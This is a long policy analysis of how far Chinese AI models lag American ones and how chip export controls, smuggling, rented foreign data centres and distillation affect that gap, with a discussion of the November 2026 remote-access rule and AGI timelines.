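If Amodei's guess about efficiency is right, the chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 would have been equivalent to six to ten weeks of progress. That is a much larger share of the American lead if Chinese models are four months behind than if they are two years behind. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months, but they compare different models on different tests, and both sides of the chip dispute use them.

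### From a test score to a number of months

An analyst can measure how far a Chinese model lags by finding the date when an American model first scored as high, then counting the months since. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

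Suppose that on 1 May 2026 the best Chinese model scores 153. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to pass that score, on 18 November 2025, so the Chinese model would be 164 days behind, or about 5.4 months.

The analyst can also divide the gap in points by the rate of progress. If the best American model on 1 May scores 161.3, it is 8.3 points ahead. The best American score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8.3 points takes about 6.6 months.

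The two answers differ because American models improve in jumps rather than a little every day. China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about five months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 1.6 points more than its previous best model. That release added 1.3 months to Kimi's lag by points but did not change its lag by date.

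Small errors in the scores also change the estimated lag. The example assumes a score of 161.3, but Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.35 in May 2026, which would cut the points-based lag from 6.6 months to 5.1. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.9 points between two editions of the index without any change to the model, equivalent to about a month and a half. A one-month difference between two published estimates therefore means very little.

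### The main estimates

Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it calculates how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the series ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's later scores.

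In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. It counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer clearly better, allowing for statistical error. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of eight points, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

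In an April evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and used a method from school testing to estimate the abilities of the models and the difficulties of the tasks that best fit all the results. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

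CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it doesn't always find a wide gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this June 2026 model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, about four months earlier.

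Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 separate tasks, and the high end from simulated attacks on whole networks. On one simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of an American model seven months older, which puts its lag on that test above that range. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

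The advocates' own figures, such as Anthropic's "at least several months", are less precise. In June 2025 Sacks said China was perhaps three to six months behind, and that November Huang said it was "nanoseconds behind". Sacks's range fits the lower estimates from testing, but no test supports Huang's phrase taken literally.

Two estimates from autumn 2026 suggest different trends. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from 5 October that the best Chinese model scored 3 percent below the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited a late November estimate from Epoch AI that put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind,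 and suggested that the gap might grow to nine.

| Source | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Leaves out 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Open does not mean Chinese |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | About 8 months | One Chinese model |
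| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months, or 4 on hacking | Lags calculated from release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models on hacking | 4–7 months | One skill |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Top models of both countries | "At least several months" | No method given |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | LiveBench scores | 3 percent | A score difference, not a lag |
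| Epoch AI, cited by Ahmed, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and American models | 6–7 months | One Chinese model |

### Open models, unreleased models and real work

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is similar to its estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, though OpenAI has published an open model and Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed. Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to be holding back their best models. If that continues, comparisons based on open models will make China look further behind than it is.

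American developers also have models that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. When CAISI tested models on turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, compared with 41 percent for the publicly available GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. An index of public models would have missed Mythos Preview's lead. Unreleased models matter especially to anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research, because a developer can use a model to help build its successor months before selling it. Chinese developers may also have better models in-house, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

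The choice of tests can change the result more than either of these. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's. This is partly because some public tests have become too easy. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5, too close to tell them apart. They scored 42 and 80 percent on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can also tune their models to a public test, deliberately or by training on its answers, which they cannot easily do with a private one.

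Assessments of a single model can differ widely, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after the announcement, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best American models on hacking. It completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed in all 41 attempts to achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running its own code on the target, which the best American models managed about 20 times.

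These results are compatible. A company that wants web pages might have no reason to pay for an American model, while an intelligence agency would notice a large difference. Axios's headline was justified for making web pages, but the case for denying chips depends mostly on other kinds of work, such as cyberattacks and AI research.

Price also affects how much a lag matters. UK AISI compared the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Many customers would accept a model that is several months behind for a forty-fifth of the price. Sacks and Krishnan measure the race by market share, so the price difference may worry them more than the lag.

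### How a steady lag can hide a growing difference

A lag in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows, if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models. If Chinese models had stayed exactly seven months behind throughout, the gap would have grown from less than five points, at the earlier rate of about eight points a year, to almost nine at the current rate of 15.

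METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete illustrates the effect. If that length doubles every seven months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, a model that far behind can handle tasks less than a third as long.

The gap could become enormous if AI began to do most AI research. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI systems doing research make ten years' worth of progress in one year, so a rival six months behind would be missing five years' worth of progress at the old speed. Someone who expects this has good reason to care about a six-month lead that would be trivial in an ordinary industry.

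The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability widens. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind because it matched an American model from February 2026. Two months after that American model came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 was far below them. UK AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. China's lag on these tasks will grow by a month every month until a Chinese model does so.

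### DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026

The American lead was unusually small when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI had passed between September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, and mid-December. R1 was therefore between one and a little over four months behind. The smallest lag in Epoch AI's series is four months, so R1 must have been close to that minimum.

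The lag then grew to about eight months by December 2025. This is consistent with a delayed effect of the chip controls, since DeepSeek probably still had chips from before the October 2023 ban, and a ban takes a year or more to affect models. But American developers also spent heavily on data centres that year, which would have widened the gap without any controls. The gap also did not keep growing, as Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind in April 2026.

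DeepSeek's next models allow a rough test of how much compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train V3.2, released in December 2025. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly 16 times as many. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a developer with a sixteenth of the training compute should be about two years behind, but V3.2 was seven or eight months behind.

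So DeepSeek did much better than the amount of compute alone would predict. Critics of the controls can say that clever engineering made up for the missing chips, while supporters can say that DeepSeek copied American models through distillation, which lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers only final training runs, not the experiments behind them. But it is evidence against any simple conversion of a compute gap into a lead in months, including the rough check of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months.

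V4 Pro, from April 2026, is weaker evidence that China can manage without American chips. Anthropic says that the US government and the press have reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips that exporters may not sell to China. If those reports are right, V4 Pro mainly shows that DeepSeek evaded the controls, and it was still eight months behind American models on CAISI's tests.

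Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure comes from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, which scored 81.1 on LiveBench while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 possible points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither measures how long DeepSeek would take to close the gap. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

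### The same gap as evidence for both camps

Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, attributed the gains to Chinese expertise and skill in adapting models to Chinese chips. The Business Times reports that the gains "raise questions about the usefulness" of the chip restrictions. This reading also serves Nvidia's interests, because a policy that costs American companies sales looks foolish if China stays a few months behind anyway.

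Anthropic argues that a similar gap is narrow because Chinese developers evade export controls and distill American models, so it treats the gap as a reason for tighter controls. This would explain how those developers do so well with so little compute.

The claim that the controls failed implies that the gap would be about the same without them, while the claim that loopholes are to blame implies that it would be much wider if the government closed them. Both could be partly right. For example, the controls might have widened the American lead from two months to six, while evasion kept it from reaching 18. The controls would then have achieved something and stricter ones might achieve more, but a researcher could not infer either from a measured lag of six months.

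Three kinds of evidence could help separate the readings:

- One Chinese developer loses access to chips while its rivals keep theirs. If it falls behind them, chips matter.
- American developers block most distillation while China's chip supply stays the same. If Chinese models fall behind, copying was doing much of the work.
- Chinese developers get many more chips, as they would if Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If the gap does not shrink within two years or so, compute was not the main obstacle.

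### What Chinese developers say about chips

The nearest thing to the first kind of evidence is a Reuters report, cited by Ahmed, that Z.ai delayed releases after its access to chips shrank. This suggests that the shortage slows at least one leading developer, but not by how much. Companies delay products for many reasons, and GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months is hardly different from the six months that CAISI's comparison implies for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips also suggests that the shortage slows development.

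Chinese executives have spoken fairly openly about their shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

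Anthropic reports that other executives fear China will fall further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. That dismissal contradicts part of Huang's case for selling chips to China, but Anthropic chose the quotation and does not name the speaker.

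These executives have interests too. If they want Beijing to allow more imports, they have reason to stress the shortage, which also gives them an excuse for a disappointing model. But telling customers and investors that they lack the means to catch up is bad advertising. Anthropic says that the Chinese voices calling the controls futile come mainly from officials and state media, who may hope to influence Washington. The developers' account deserves more weight because they have to build models with the chips they can get.

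Their statements make it hard to believe that the controls have no effect, but none of them estimates the effect in months. Lin's remark suggests that some of the effect would not immediately appear in the gap between models. If a company uses its scarce chips to serve customers instead of running experiments, the harm may not show until its next model.

The November 2026 rule on rented data centres may also allow a comparison among Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If BIS enforces the rule, and those two companies lose ground by 2028 to Chinese rivals that relied less on foreign data centres, reduced access to American chips will be the most likely reason.

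## Smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation

Denying China chips helps the United States only if Chinese developers cannot get the same computing power some other way. They can have chips smuggled into China, rent chips that stay abroad, or copy American models through distillation. Smuggling was illegal from the start, but Chinese companies rented chips abroad fairly openly until November 2026.

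### How many chips do smugglers move?

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would make smuggling a minor problem, but the high end is more chips than xAI had in Colossus a year later.

At about $24,000 a chip, the median comes to $3.4 billion. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported a similar rate, with at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China in the three months after the H20 ban. Miller recalls that Huang, by contrast, claimed there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling.

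In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also alleged that the defendants used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

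$2.5 billion would buy about 100,000 chips if chips made up the whole price, so the true number was probably lower. Even so, one alleged customer would have handled more than the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thought a smuggler could hide.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

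The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. It also listed six related companies that day, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

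One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. It had lent money to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed that had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. In *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous", says Apex never diverted restricted chips and promises to fight the decision.

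Other critics thought Commerce had done too little. Ricketts said it still had to explain to Congress why the listing took so long. McGuire objected that Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List entry to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Without it, he thought, the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, which would mean the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

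The listing should have little immediate effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips, which Nvidia had already cut off. It may have more effect on Megaspeed's existing data centres, because licence applications for replacement equipment now face a presumption of denial. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* notes that the listing does not ban all business with the seven companies.

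Huang's troubles seem to have hurried Commerce's decision to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The next day Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, but it added Megaspeed on the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

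The government also released its rule on rented computing power four days after he resigned. The 132-page rule was too long to have been written in those four days, and the Megaspeed investigation was about two years old, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The scandal also led Nvidia to set up a board committee on export controls and national security.

### Why the law covered chips but not rented computing

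Export law traditionally regulates the movement of goods, software and technical information. A data centre that rents out computing power sends its customer only the results. BIS had advised, in a passage that WilmerHale quotes, that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology".

A Malaysian company could thus buy chips that a Chinese company could not, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to the Chinese company. The May 2025 guidance warned that training models for Chinese customers might indicate military use, but did not forbid renting in general.

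This was public knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that Meta had about that much worldwide at the start of 2024.

Some analysts thought that renting data centres to Chinese developers might give Washington leverage over them, since the owners can cut off their access. Miller says the Trump administration did little to develop that leverage or to keep companies linked to China's military out of the data centres.

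He cites estimates that remote access could grow from a fifth of Chinese technology businesses' AI computing power to a third in 2027. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP's figure for the present is slightly higher, at a quarter by the end of 2026, and that its figure for the end of 2027 is also a third. The two sets of numbers may share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

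A fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents, and a quarter of IFP's higher estimate would be about 1.15 million. If IFP's forecasts for 2027 are right, a third of that year's total would be about 2.9 million. Renting therefore appears to give China much more compute than smuggling does, even if smugglers brought in 140,000 chips every year.

Some of this capacity reportedly went into leading models. Kratsios said in 2026 that Moonshot had most likely trained part of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. His post is weaker evidence than a court record. A developer could also have rented Blackwells, used smuggled ones, or both.

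### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its two main controls have different exemptions.

| | Shipments to five countries | Data centres serving Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Anywhere outside the United States |
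| What needs a licence | Any shipment of advanced AI chips or servers | Chips for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| Exemption for American operators | Yes, if the supplier reports each month | No |
| Other main exemption | Several narrow ones | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Case by case |

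Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company each want to install Nvidia chips in Johor. Under the five-country control, the Malaysian company's shipment needs a licence, but Microsoft's doesn't as long as the supplier reports the product, its performance, the quantity and the companies involved. Microsoft does need a licence if it then rents a large share of its chips to ByteDance.

The threshold for a "large" data centre is low, at 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed it. 758 chips is about a third of 1 percent of the number in Colossus in June 2025. A data centre that was already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving its Chinese customers.

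To enforce this, BIS makes the chip seller responsible for finding out who rents the chips. The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers a middleman who rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

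BIS says it chose the five countries because chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted. According to The National Law Review, BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. It can also add countries. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the release, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

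### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The rule would still let ByteDance rent capacity in Virginia. Washington can more easily monitor an American operator or order it to stop, but a model trained in Virginia is just as capable as one trained in Johor.

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or product a user sees, are a large part of ByteDance's business. The exemption requires that customers use the system only for recommendations and that someone report it to BIS. The same chips can train a language model overnight, and an inspector would have to check what the chips were running to notice.

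A Chinese company might also rent chips at many sites. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they pool their resources, so the rule should cover a large training run, whose chips have to work together. Inference is easier to divide because each copy of a model can run on its own. A company that rented just under the limit at each of 133 unconnected sites would have about 100,000 H100s, if it could find that many willing operators. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

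The legal basis for restricting chip rental is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now restricts renting through its controls on the chips themselves. It treats a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer" that needs permission, even if the chip stays where it is. The law firm WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of this approach.

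BIS also claims that some of the renting was already illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this wording always covered data centres where a Chinese remote user had more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants violators to report themselves. This will surprise operators who relied on BIS's advice that renting was not an export. If a court rejects the interpretation, BIS can still apply the new rule to future cases, unless the court rejects that too.

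BIS's limited commitment to the rule is another weakness. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Lutnick's department now has to enforce the tighter rules on renting that he had resisted.

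### Security, not AGI

Officials justified these measures on security grounds. BIS says the rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using American-based computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Its press release describes closing a way around existing restrictions, and Megaspeed was listed because of the risk of diversion. None of these statements relies on a date for AGI.

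The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips and models, but the term is a new name for AI rather than a forecast. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that Trump had ordered the change in September and defined "super intelligence" to cover the same technologies as the legal term "artificial intelligence", so it includes ordinary image classifiers.

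AGI still affects how much the rule matters. If the rule removed a fifth of China's computing power, developers would need about two months to make up the loss at Amodei's fourfold annual efficiency gain, or five months at his team's older rate of 1.68-fold. If it removed a third, they would need about three and a half or nine months. These are national averages. ByteDance and Alibaba, which reportedly train their flagship models abroad, could lose more, though BIS may approve some of their suppliers' applications.

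Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the restrictions would slow Chinese AI companies but give Chinese chipmakers the whole domestic market. The slowdown should come first, because Huawei already has more customers than it can supply.

### How location checks would work

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The version introduced in 2025 would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location before export, starting six months after the bill becomes law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill that includes the Act.

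One method is to time a chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy.

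The chip also needs a secret key to prove that it is the one answering. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a decoy in Malaysia to reply in its place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but then BIS would at least know which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them. Dummy servers would be much less useful against such a check than against a visiting inspector.

Location checks do not, however, stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A check on a chip in Johor that serves ByteDance would correctly show that the chip is in Johor. Limiting Chinese access to compute therefore requires both location checks and the rule on data-centre customers.

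### How much does distillation save?

Anthropic made the most detailed allegation about distillation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their models on the answers. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

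Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, disputed how much this explains. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have much effect on a new model, though he took the larger totals more seriously. American critics mention DeepSeek more than any other company, but its small share of the exchanges weakens the popular claim that it owes its success to copying Claude. The figures don't cover anything DeepSeek may have copied from other American companies.

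A small number of good examples can still help a great deal. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek describes training a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. That model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current best models may require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training, both of which take a lot of compute.

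A rough estimate suggests that chips are still needed mainly for work other than training on the exchanges. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per token for each active parameter, and DeepSeek-V3.2 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. Training it on all the exchanges would therefore take about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, less than 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for V3.2.

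Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because copying at scale takes advanced chips. On these numbers, the copying itself takes so little compute that the controls would hardly affect it, though they would affect the other 99 percent of the compute, which goes into producing a base model good enough to learn from the copied answers. Distillation can help a developer catch up with an existing model, but the developer still needs chips to build the base model and to serve millions of customers.

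Distillation also works only on models the copier can query. If an American developer keeps its best model in-house to speed up research, a Chinese developer would have to steal the model or its secrets. Someone who expects AI to build its own successors in-house should therefore worry less about distillation and more about theft, as Aschenbrenner did.

### Can anyone hide millions of chips?

Amodei's claim that tens of thousands of chips can be hidden but millions cannot seems to understate how many can be smuggled. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is 140,000 chips in a single year, and the Supermicro indictment alleges billions of dollars of sales to one suspicious customer. His claim that millions cannot be hidden holds up better, since neither Grunewald and Fist's estimate nor the Financial Times' is close to a million chips a year.

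Smugglers also have fewer boxes to hide as chips improve. About 293,000 B300s match the processing power of a million H100s. Amodei was counting chips of the generation that developers would be using in 2026 or 2027, so the processing power needed to meet his threshold rises too, but a Chinese developer with a more efficient method could achieve a lot with less.

The Megaspeed case shows a bigger problem with the claim, which is that officials can notice suspicious trade without stopping it. Commerce noticed suspicious trade in 2024 but did not act publicly against the company until late 2026. A two-year delay is tolerable if AGI is 15 years away, but it would have used up most of the time between Amodei's January 2025 essay and the powerful AI he expected by 2027.

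Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without anyone having to hide them. They apparently had the use of around half a million to a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, mostly under contracts that operators thought were legal. A million H100s with their servers and cooling draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, which is hard to conceal. BIS now needs to identify the customers, which is much harder because a Chinese company can rent through a local firm. The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 will be an early sign of how many operators are willing to tell BIS whom they serve.

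## The case for looser controls if AGI is further off

Every chip restriction loses American companies customers, and some critics think the benefits don't justify the loss. Some argue that AI far beyond human ability is not coming soon, so there is no decisive lead to protect. Others accept that very capable AI may come soon but think it will take decades to change how strong a country is. Fast progress in AI would weaken the first argument but have little effect on the second.

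### The Brookings argument

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the H200 sales in February. It starts from an article by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. They thought rivals would find superintelligence hard to imitate quickly, so if it was achievable, Washington should tighten the controls as far as it could enforce them. The Brookings essay accepts much of that reasoning but doubts the premise:

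1. A strict chip ban might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, was just a few years away and needed chips only America had. Delaying China for those years would have given the United States a permanent advantage.
2. Scaling up models now "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs.
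3. Progress will come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding and legal tools, while the leading models become hard to tell apart.
4. With no decisive lead at stake, the controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

Even if scaling had stopped, it would not follow that controls should be loosened, because imminent superintelligence may not be the only good reason for strict controls. The essay cites Miller's account that officials imposed the 2022 controls because they thought advanced chips would drive progress in AI. They could believe that without expecting superintelligence. AI could also upset the military balance long before it surpassed people at everything.

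The essay also expressed doubt that the controls did much, noting that Z.ai had built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips. That example is less convincing now. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a source who told Reuters that the new limits on rented data centres could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already behind schedule, until early 2027 or later. The limits would matter little to Z.ai if it could manage on Chinese chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has also admitted that training of its models will slow.

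The essay said it was clear that Washington would loosen the controls further. The looser H200 licensing rules are still in place, but Washington tightened the rules on renting in November. According to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said Washington would go further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

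### Did AI progress level off?

METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The Brookings essay therefore described a plateau about four months into the speed-up METR later measured.

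METR's explanation supports part of the essay. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and it attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But the AI systems helping with that research also need chips to run.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

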